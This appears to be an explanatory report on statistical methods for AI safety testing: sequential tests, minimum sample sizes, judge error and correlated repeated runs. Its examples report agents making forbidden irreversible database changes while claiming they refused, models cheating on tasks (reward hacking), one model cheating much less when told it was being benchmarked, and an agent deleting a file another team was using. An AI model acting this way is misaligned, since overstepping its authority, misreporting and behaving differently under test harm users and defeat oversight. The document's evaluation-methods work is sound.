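The choice of bet affects how long the test takes but not the error guarantee. A tester who bets on a failure rate of 1% would need only 32 safe runs in a row to pass a model, but would need about 24 more to recover from each failure. If the model's true failure rate were 5%, the wealth would usually shrink, and the model might never pass despite being well within the limit.

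E-processes need less planning than group sequential tests. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the threshold stays the same at every look and that researchers need not decide in advance how many looks to take. Some medical designs already let researchers change the sample size partway through a trial, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these designs are formally equivalent to tests built from a sequence of such bets.

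According to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), existing anytime-valid tests, which allow results to be checked at any point, often need nearly twice the sample of a single planned test to have the same chance of detecting an effect. In one comparison, a single test detected the effect 90% of the time, while an e-process test with at most 510 observations detected it only 44% of the time. The paper's own method, which predicts the planned test's result, detected it 91% of the time with the same maximum number of observations. Similarly, in the Michigan figures, BRAVO at the end of the round needs about twice as many ballots as MINERVA.

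Huang and colleagues, however, note that the test behind BRAVO has the smallest *expected* sample size of any test with the same risk limit, if the reported share is right and there is no maximum sample size. An anytime-valid test may therefore save work on average for a tester who can keep adding items, but a few planned looks will often be better if the tester can use only a fixed number of items.

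### How much testing can early stopping save?

Testers often want to estimate a score rather than reach a verdict, and repeated checks raise the risk of error there too. A standard 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true score only if the tester fixed the number of items in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) instead builds a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. The method runs a separate bet against every possible score, and each interval consists of the scores whose bets have not reached $20.

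Hsu and Shekhar also tried to shorten the intervals by using earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions at random worked better. Testers can therefore benefit from early stopping without a complicated method for choosing questions.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM measured how much computation early stopping could save, using real benchmark results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with 600 questions, added 100 at a time and used Pocock's method to correct for the repeated checks. Stopping when the 95% interval was ±2.5 points or narrower saved about 80% of the computation needed to run all 14,400 questions.

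Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score. The full benchmark gives an interval of about ±1.35 points. The researchers needed about 15% of the questions for an interval of ±3 points, and about half for ±1.5 points. These figures are close to what the standard error formula predicts, so a tester who knew roughly how much the scores varied could have planned a fixed sample of about the right size. Sequential testing is most useful when the tester does not know that variation in advance.

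Early stopping has a clearer advantage when the tester needs a pass-or-fail verdict, because models far from the limit need few items. In another experiment, Arviv and colleagues dropped any model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points, and scored the rest to within ±2 points. They rejected 86 models early and used 30% of the full computation, compared with 50% without the cut-off.

They also compared 1,000 pairs of models and could tell 76% of the pairs apart with the sequential method, against 55% with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison favours the sequential method because it could use the whole benchmark for close pairs. The researchers acknowledge that their fixed-sample test is more powerful for a given number of questions.

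These results are for accuracy on image questions, not safety failures. The method assumes independent items, a roughly normal distribution and a maximum number of looks at the data set in advance. A safety test with only a few failures per round may not meet the normality assumption. For such a test, an e-process that works directly with the individual passes and failures would be a better choice.

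### Small rounds and changing models

None of these methods can add information to a small round. With the 5% bet above, 50 safe runs out of 50 would turn $1 into only $14.93, so a 50-item round could never pass a model by itself. Officials who use a valid stopping rule still need minimum round sizes.

Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but only when performance was very poor. One of their experiments tested a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The acceptable minimum was 83%. An auditor who tested only a category with 58% agreement, and whose bets assumed the correct agreement rate, would need about 17 items on average to show that the category was below the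 minimum, compared with about 980 for a category with 80% agreement.

An auditor who seeks out weak categories cannot use the results to estimate average performance. Zhou and colleagues also found that audits with less effective search strategies often passed systems with a serious weakness. These passes were statistically valid, but they meant only that the search had not found the weakness.

The error guarantees also assume that every round measures the same thing, and an update to the model can break that assumption. Suppose a tester has built up $15 from safe runs when the developer releases an update that raises the failure rate to 12%. Six more safe runs would bring the total above $20, and the chance of six in a row is still 46%. The updated model would then pass largely because of the previous version's results. To test the new version against the limit, the tester must start again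 from $1. A different kind of e-process can help detect the change.

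## How large must a round be to test a model's failure rate?

Broadrick and colleagues worked out minimum round sizes only for elections, but their reasoning does not depend on ballots or a 50% threshold. Safety testers can use it to choose a round size that seldom gives the wrong answer on whether a model's failure rate exceeds the limit.

### Adapting the election formula

Let L be the failure limit and p the model's true failure rate. For a round of n independent items to mislead, the sampling error must be larger than the gap between p and L. Setting that gap equal to z standard errors and solving for n gives

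n ≈ z² p(1 − p) / (p − L)²

As before, z is 2.33 for a misleading limit of 0.01. With L = 1/2 and p = (1 + m)/2, the formula becomes the election version, z²(1 − m²)/m².

Suppose the failure limit is 1% and the model really fails 2% of the time. The formula gives 1,061 items for a 1% chance of false reassurance. In a round of only 100 items, the model would pass if it failed at most once, which has a probability of

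0.98^100 + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99 = 0.133 + 0.271 = 0.403

So a model that fails twice as often as the limit allows has a 40% chance of passing.

False alarms need rounds of a similar size. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% should pass, and the formula gives 1,077 items for a 1% chance that it fails the round. The table compares the exact binomial chances with the bell-curve approximation behind the formula:

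| Items | Failures allowed | 2% model passes, exact | 2% model passes, approximate | 0.5% model fails, exact | 0.5% model fails, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40.3% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 23.9% |
| 300 | 3 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| 500 | 5 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The approximation is poor for small rounds because failures come in whole numbers. In a round of 100 items, the 2% model has a 27% chance of exactly one failure, which is right on the limit and passes. The bell curve assigns zero probability to a result exactly on the limit. Even in large rounds, a single item can matter. With 999 items instead of 1,000, ten failures would be just over 1%, so a model could have at most nine and still pass. That lowers the chance of false reassurance to 0.5% but raises the chance of a false alarm to 3.1%. A tester should therefore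 use the formula for a first estimate and check the planned round with the binomial distribution.

A lower limit on the failure rate requires more test items. To catch a model that fails at twice the limit, with a 1% chance of false reassurance, a tester needs about 87 items if the limit is 10%, 1,061 if it is 1%, and 10,800 if it is 0.1%.

The tester also has to decide how small an excess over the limit the round must detect. With a 1% limit, detecting a true rate of 1.5% takes about 3,200 items, and detecting a true rate of 1.1% takes about 59,000. Election officials can plan with a reported margin, but a tester may have only the previous round's result, which a model update could have made obsolete.

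If the true rate is exactly at the limit, no round is large enough to give a reliable verdict. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 74% chance of passing the 100-item round and a 58% chance of passing the 1,000-item round, and the chance approaches 50% as the round grows. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves the same result for factories that approve a manufacturing process when its measured quality reaches a fixed score. A larger sample narrows the range of true values for which the verdict is unreliable but never eliminates it.

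### Rounds with no failures

The 1,000-item round is likely to catch a model that fails 2% of the time, but a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes more than half the time, so a pass does not show that the rate is below 1%. To show that, a tester needs a stricter pass mark, and the strictest allows no failures.

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent items without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs a round so long that a model with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

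(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The exact answer is 299 items for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The calculation can also start from the size of the round. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the upper bound on the failure rate after n items with no failures as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 5%, 50 items with no failures show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%, and 100 show that it is below 3.0%.

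A zero-failure rule protects strongly against false reassurance but produces many false alarms. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass a 299-item round only 22% of the time. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail about one round in four.

A tester can allow some failures by planning a longer round. For the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the round needs 473 items with one failure allowed and 628 with two. But the tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. Someone who runs 299 items, sees one failure and then extends the round to 473 has given the model a second chance to pass. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

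Published safety grades can require more precision than the test provides. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Its top grade requires that at most 0.1% of responses break the benchmark's rules. The test also includes 264 unmodified prompts as a baseline, and the published percentages are consistent with each model giving one response per prompt. A single violation would then be 0.38% of responses, so a model can earn the top baseline grade only if it has no violations. If every response were judged correctly, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, five times the grade's limit, would have a 27% chance of earning that grade. Finding no violations in 264 responses supports a limit of about 1.1%.

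### How much evidence does a clean round provide?

A clean round can also be weak evidence without being worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures its strength with a likelihood ratio, the same tool that BRAVO applies to ballots. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, an unacceptable one p₁ and an acceptable one p₀. After n clean items, the ratio is

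Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

A tester multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ. A value of 1 means the round provided no evidence, and a value near 0 means it provided strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example is a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 clean responses give a Λ of 0.77. A tester who began with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unacceptable from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, Λ is about 0.07, and the probability drops to about 7%. So 520 clean responses are good evidence about a fairly common failure but weak evidence about a rare one.

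Setting a target for Λ gives a minimum round size. Kaur calculates these sizes for clean rounds, always taking the acceptable rate as half the unacceptable one:

| Unacceptable rate | Clean items to halve the odds | Clean items to cut the odds tenfold | Clean items to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
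| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If the largest benchmark testers can run has N items, a result with no failures can halve the odds that a model is unsafe only when the unacceptable failure rate is above about 1.39/N. Kaur sets N at 100,000, which puts the boundary at about 0.0014%, or 1 failure in 72,000 runs. Below that rate, even a perfect result on the largest benchmark can't halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates, but argues that testers would need other kinds of evidence for any that are.

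The algebra is sound, and Kaur acknowledges that it is elementary, but the conclusions depend on the choice of budget and of the two failure rates. A tester who could run a million items would have a boundary ten times lower. For the 520-prompt example with an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, Λ would be 0.59 if the acceptable rate were zero and 0.95 if it were 0.09%. Choosing a lower acceptable rate strengthens the evidence only up to a limit, but choosing one close to the unacceptable rate can make almost any clean round look uninformative.

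Kaur also compares a clean round with a round that has a single failure, and concludes that the clean round is stronger evidence when the unacceptable failure rate is high enough, which for 520 prompts means above about 0.13%. A tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts if the rate is 1%, or about three if it is 0.5%. As Kaur notes, seeing only one failure in these cases is therefore also evidence for the *lower* rate, though weaker evidence than a clean round. When the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a single failure counts against the model, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

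The analysis assumes that trials are independent, which may not hold for related prompts or repeated runs. It also assumes a fixed scoring rule. Counting borderline answers as failures would raise the failure rate, possibly above the boundary, but the test would then measure a broader kind of failure. Kaur applies the same formula to skilled testers who adapt their attacks as they go. They can get much more evidence from each attempt if their attacks usually succeed against unsafe models and fail against safe ones.

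A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur measured shared vocabulary and found that prompts within two public benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. This comparison does not show how well the benchmarks match real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

### Who has to prove what

An election audit puts the burden of proof on the reported result. If the win was close, a small sample can't confirm it just because nothing in the sample looks alarming, so officials have to keep drawing ballots.

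If a tester approves any model that shows no failures, a smaller test makes approval more likely. A model with a 2% failure rate has a 67% chance of showing no failures on 20 items and a 0.2% chance on 299. Under this rule, a developer who wanted to pass would have a reason to test less.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), puts the burden of proof on anyone making a negative capability claim, which is a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous at a rate that matters for policy. Their test assumes that the model's success rate at the dangerous task is at or above a threshold, and accepts the claim only if the results make that assumption implausible. An evaluation with too few items therefore can't support the claim, even if the model fails every item. They applied the method to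 published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But with a 1% threshold and a 5% chance of error, even a sequential test needs at least 299 items without a failure. If a tester accepted the claim after fewer, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass more than 5% of the time. Stopping early therefore saves items only compared with a longer planned test, such as one that allows a few failures.

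A tester who finds "no significant difference" between an update and its predecessor may have tested too few prompts to detect one. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. By comparison, 299 prompts with no failures can show that a single model's rate is below 1%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test in such cases. The tester chooses in advance how large a difference would matter, then must show that the true difference is smaller. Their paper is about experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm, where they argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

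Kaur bases the round size on how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the tester starts from even odds, a clean round must cut the odds that the model is unsafe a hundredfold before release makes sense. That takes 915 items for an unacceptable rate of 1% and 9,204 for 0.1%. The starting odds are a judgement, and a tester who was already fairly confident in the model would need fewer items.

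Readers often lack the information to make this calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate. If testers report seeing no harmful outputs, readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate unless they know how many items the testers ran.

### When the judge makes mistakes

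The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe runs, the expected measured failure rate is

measured rate = r p + f(1 − p)

When failures are rare, nearly all runs are safe, so even a small false-positive rate f can produce more false detections than real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the site's rules. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the flagged items are false detections and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. Missed violations distort the estimate less, because a judge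 that misses 10% of them lowers the measured rate by only a tenth.

A larger round does not remove this error. Suppose the failure limit is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of about 1.4%. With this judge, the model would fail the 1,000-item round about 85% of the time, compared with 1.3% of the time with a perfect judge, and it would fail larger rounds even more often.

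Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by moving the limit. A model exactly at the failure limit L should have a measured rate of

adjusted limit = f + (r − f)L

In the example, the adjusted limit is 1.89%. A model with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 2.78%. The gap between the model and the limit therefore shrinks from 1 point to 0.89 points, and the measured scores vary more. With these numbers, the round-size formula gives about 1,850 items for a 1% chance of false reassurance, up from 1,061 with a perfect judge.

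That figure assumes the tester knows r and f exactly. In practice, they have to be estimated from a sample of responses labelled by people, so Feng and colleagues make the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty. In a comparison with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a failure limit of 25%, every practical method did worse than a test that used the judge's true error rates.

The need for human labels is a bigger problem when failures are rare. In the 1% example, estimating f from 1,000 safe responses would add about as much variance as the sampling error in the 1,850-item round. People would already have labelled almost enough responses to run the original test without the judge. The judge saves work mainly if the tester can reuse the error estimates in many rounds, which requires the judge's accuracy to stay the same.

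A judge's estimated error rates may not carry over even to another set of responses. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 859 responses and found that it missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. A judge with those error rates would report a failure rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even a perfectly safe one. The benchmark's measured rate was only 11.1% on unmodified prompts and 18.7% on jailbreaks, so the judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there than among the 859 labelled responses. Correcting the benchmark's results with the error rates from the labelled responses would give a negative failure rate. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise.

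If a judge missed 16.4% of failures but never flagged a safe response, the minimum would rise from 299 clean items to 357. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, even a model that never failed would have only a 5% chance of a clean result on 299 items.

In the worst case, the automated check cannot detect the failure at all. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check looked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. A separate language-model judge often detected quality problems, but its scores did not affect the result. Zhang and colleagues point out that a statistical correction cannot recover the true failure rate from a check that reports zero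 because it never responds to the failures being measured. Running more conversations through the check would not have helped, since the agent would have passed whether or not it was working properly.

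## Do repeated runs of the same prompt count as separate items?

The round sizes calculated so far assume independent items, but testers often run each prompt several times, partly because new prompts take work to write. A model that has just failed a prompt is usually more likely to fail it again than to fail one chosen at random, so a second run of the same prompt adds less information about the overall failure rate than a run of a new prompt.

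### Variation between prompts and between runs

Suppose two models each have a failure rate of 10%. Model A has a 10% chance of failing on each run of any prompt. Model B fails every run on one prompt in ten and never fails on the others. A tester runs 20 prompts five times each. For model A, the 100 runs are as informative as single runs of 100 different prompts. For model B, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so the tester learns no more than from running each prompt once.

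Most models are somewhere in between. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

If the average failure rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). Differences between prompts contribute ρp(1 − p), and differences between runs of one prompt contribute the remaining (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). When a tester runs m prompts k times each, the average covers m prompts but mk runs, so the observed failure rate has variance

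ρp(1 − p)/m + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(mk) = [p(1 − p)/(mk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance for mk independent items. The second, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give as much information as the correlated runs.

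For example, 25 scenarios run five times each make 125 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.48, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, and the effective sample size is about 43. More repeats would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 25/ρ, or about 52. Running 125 different scenarios once each would give 125 independent items for the same number of runs.

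The figure of 0.48 comes from a pilot of ClawsBench, a test of AI agents that ran each task 30 times. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, points out that ClawsBench calculated it from scores on a continuous scale, so it may not apply to yes-or-no failures. Khurdi's own test, AgentRelBench, records whether an agent caused damage, and most of its correlations are lower:

| Source of ρ | ρ | Design effect, 5 runs each | Effective size of 125 runs | Maximum for 25 scenarios |
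|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0 | 1.00 | 125 | No maximum |
| AgentRelBench, models used in development | 0.124 | 1.50 | 84 | 202 |
| AgentRelBench, five later models | 0.212 | 1.85 | 68 | 118 |
| The same five models, only tasks with damage | 0.306 | 2.22 | 56 | 82 |
| ClawsBench | 0.48 | 2.92 | 43 | 52 |
| Identical repeats | 1 | 5.00 | 25 | 25 |

Khurdi's correlations pool several models, so they partly reflect differences between models. A tester planning rounds for one model should estimate ρ from that model's own repeated runs.

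The design effect also increases the minimum round size. With five runs per prompt and a ρ of 0.48, catching a 2% failure rate under a 1% limit takes about 3,100 runs on 620 prompts, instead of 1,061 independent items. Repeated runs also weaken the evidence from a round with no failures. With 95% confidence, 300 clean runs would show that the failure rate is below 1% if the runs were independent, but only that it is below 4.9% if they came from 60 prompts that each gave the same result all five times.

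### More prompts or more runs?

The effective sample size of 43 applies when the 25 scenarios represent a much larger set of situations. If a tester wants only the failure rate on those 25 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no sampling error. The only uncertainty then comes from differences between runs of the same scenario, and the 125 runs give as precise an estimate as 125/(1 − 0.48) = 240 independent items.

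For a fixed number of runs, using each prompt once gives the most precise estimate of the average failure rate across situations, but little information about any single prompt. A prompt that fails one run in five will usually pass if it is run only once. A tester who needs to know whether the model ever fails on a particular dangerous task must run that task many times.

Repeats also make sense when scenarios are expensive to write. If a new scenario costs c times as much as a run, the most precise design for a fixed budget has about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per scenario. For example, if ρ is 0.48 and a new scenario costs 25 times as much as a run, the best number is about five.

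Repeating a prompt cannot show how a model would behave if the wording changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a scenario designed to tempt an agent to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one scenario. Still, a thousand runs of either wording would have given a precise rate for Fable 5.2 that did not apply to the other wording. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five older models and also found that simple changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often they cheated.

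### How often does a single run miss a dangerous task?

AgentRelBench measures how consistently agents cause damage. Khurdi gave nine models 20 tasks, such as reassigning customer cases, in simulated business software. In one task, the agent has to stop and wait for a review board's approval before making a change. After each run, a program compares the database with its original state and looks for irreversible changes the agent had no authority to make. No language model judges the result, which matters because models from one family made the forbidden change while saying they had refused. A judge reading only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe.

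The study included 2,128 runs. Most models ran six tasks 16 times each and the other 14 tasks eight times each, always from a fresh copy of the database. Khurdi used four models to develop the test and then tried it on three held-out models, with the criteria for success fixed in advance. Khurdi also ran a separate exploratory test on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the development group, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would have shown no damage 80% of the time. For the held-out models, the average was 57.5%, but only five pairs had produced damage. Khurdi had required at least eight for a confirmation and therefore reports the held-out result as underpowered.

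The counts for the five pairs also show how much repetition would help. The last column assumes that each pair's observed damage rate is its true rate:

| Held-out model and task | Runs with damage | Chance that one run is clean | Chance that five runs are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, service-agreement records | 12 of 16 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B, case reassignment | 10 of 16 | 38% | 0.7% |
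| Mistral Small 24B, board approval | 4 of 16 | 75% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, board approval | 12 of 32 | 63% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, board approval | 4 of 32 | 88% | 51% |
| Average | | 57.5% | 17% |

Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, compared with seven for the smallest model. It caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of that task, the board approval. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and five runs would miss it 43% of the time. A tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But with only 32 runs, the true damage rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

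Khurdi's conclusion that one-shot audits are "structurally blind" to this kind of damage is too strong for an audit that runs every task once. Mistral Small would get through all 20 tasks without damage only about 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.375 × 0.75), so one pass would probably reveal that the model was unsafe, though it might not reveal all three dangerous tasks. Opus 4.6 would get through without damage 84% of the time, because it has only one dangerous task and a single pass gives only one chance to see that task go wrong.

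The 80% figure may also be too low. A pair counts as dangerous only if damage occurred in at least one of the study's runs, and a task that goes wrong in 5% of runs would show damage in only 34% of eight-run tests. A single run is most likely to miss pairs like this, and the average would leave out many of them.

No held-out model caused damage on every run of any task. Khurdi stresses that the 42 damaging runs came from only five model-task pairs, and the number of pairs is what matters for this claim. If the pairs were independent, finding no task that always failed among five would be compatible with up to 45% of dangerous tasks failing every time. The development and exploratory models had no such task either. Including them gives 20 pairs and lowers the bound to 14%, but at least seven of the pairs involve the same board-approval task, so the uncertainty is larger than that bound suggests.

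Every run used a *temperature* of 0.6, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Khurdi expects this randomness to be the immediate cause of the variation between runs, and argues that it is realistic because deployed agents normally use random sampling too.

### Do similar scores stay similar when testers repeat the prompts?

Broadwater tested ordinary prompts instead of agent tasks in two related papers. In one of them, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater first ran about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety tests, three times each at temperature zero to imitate a standard benchmark. Broadwater then ran the same prompts many more times at several temperatures. Models with similar scores in the short test could have substantially different failure rates in the long one.

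*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a version with about 225 prompts and four models, including GPT-4o. Each prompt ran 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Similarly, models that looked alike after three or fewer runs per prompt showed differences after more runs. In a preliminary test of one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose only from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1, so a low temperature did not eliminate failures.

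More runs can separate models because they reduce the random error on a fixed set of prompts. But the short test, unlike the long one, used only temperature zero and, in its 225-prompt version, a three-level score instead of a simple count of failures. Some of the separation could therefore come from the temperature or the scoring. The cleanest comparison would keep both the same and change only the number of runs.

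Broadwater also argues that shallow testing, with few runs per prompt, substantially underestimates risk. It does underestimate how many different prompts can cause a failure, because a prompt that fails occasionally often looks safe after one run. But it should not systematically change the average failure rate. If a model fails 5.5% of runs, the expected result is 5.5% whether each prompt runs once or 100 times.

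The extra runs also provide little information about prompts outside the set. With a ρ of 0.48, three runs on each of 225 prompts have an effective sample size of 344. A hundred runs on each, or 22,500 in total, would raise it only to 464.

Broadwater treats repeated runs of a prompt as independent but warns that this is an approximation. Temporary conditions on the provider's servers could affect many runs at once, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The same could happen with different prompts if the tester runs them all in the same session.

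### What differences can Gray Swan's test detect?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

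Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but does not give the number of variants. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. The score of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably had more than one variant.

Faisal's confidence interval for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, gives a better idea of the test's precision. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. At a failure rate of 4.1%, about 139 independent items would give the same standard error. With only 25 scenarios, an effective sample size of 139 is possible only if ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is below 25/139, or 0.18. A ρ that low is plausible for rare failures and close to Khurdi's lower values. But if the interval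 was calculated as though all runs were independent, it is too narrow.

With 139 effective items for each model, the gap of 3.3 points between 0.8% and 4.1% is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 43 effective items, the gap is only 1.0 standard errors. The bell curve used in this test is also unreliable when failures are this rare. In a simplified case with 125 independent runs per model, the scores would correspond to one cheating run for one model and five for the other. If the two models were equally likely to cheat, six cheating runs would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 22% of the time.

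The same calculation for other pairs of models shows which gaps are large enough to trust. It treats the models' results as independent and uses the same effective sample size for every model:

| Scores compared | Gap in standard errors, 43 effective items | Gap in standard errors, 139 effective items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
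| Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% | 5.7 | 10.3 |

The test clearly separates the best models from the worst, but it can't distinguish most models with similar scores. To differ significantly from Astra's 0.8%, another model would need to score at least 4.6% with 139 effective items, or about 10% with 43. Whether Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differ significantly, the kind of comparison that matters most for repeated testing, depends on how strongly repeated runs of the same prompt are correlated.

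Gray Swan would need about 340 effective items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.8% and 4.1%. Even with a ρ as low as 0.124, 25 scenarios would provide at most 202 effective items, however often Gray Swan repeated them, so it would have to add scenarios.

Comparing the models scenario by scenario could be more precise. All the models faced the same scenarios, so if two models tend to cheat in the same ones, subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the variation between scenarios. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, which would allow at least a comparison across the 11 environments.

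A small set of scenarios can also hide where the failures are. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that Astra cheated in one run in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. peralice saw a similar pattern for Fable 5.2 on a different cheating benchmark. The model's average rate was about 10%, but most of that came from two environments, and nearly all the others had rates close to zero. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on that benchmark, although the two models tied on Gray Swan's.

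## Can rare failures be measured with fewer items?

A cheating rate of 0.8% shows up within a few hundred runs. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs is much harder to find, yet it would happen about 10,000 times in a billion runs. By the 3/p rule, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Measuring the rate takes even more runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that about 10 million runs would give a standard error of one-tenth of the true rate.

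Researchers have tried to measure rare failures with fewer items by making failures more common and correcting the estimate to account for this, or by extrapolating from conditions in which failures are easier to measure.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the tester has a second version of the model that fails often. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws responses from this unsafe version and gives each failure a weight, which is the probability of that response under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimated failure rate is

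p̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

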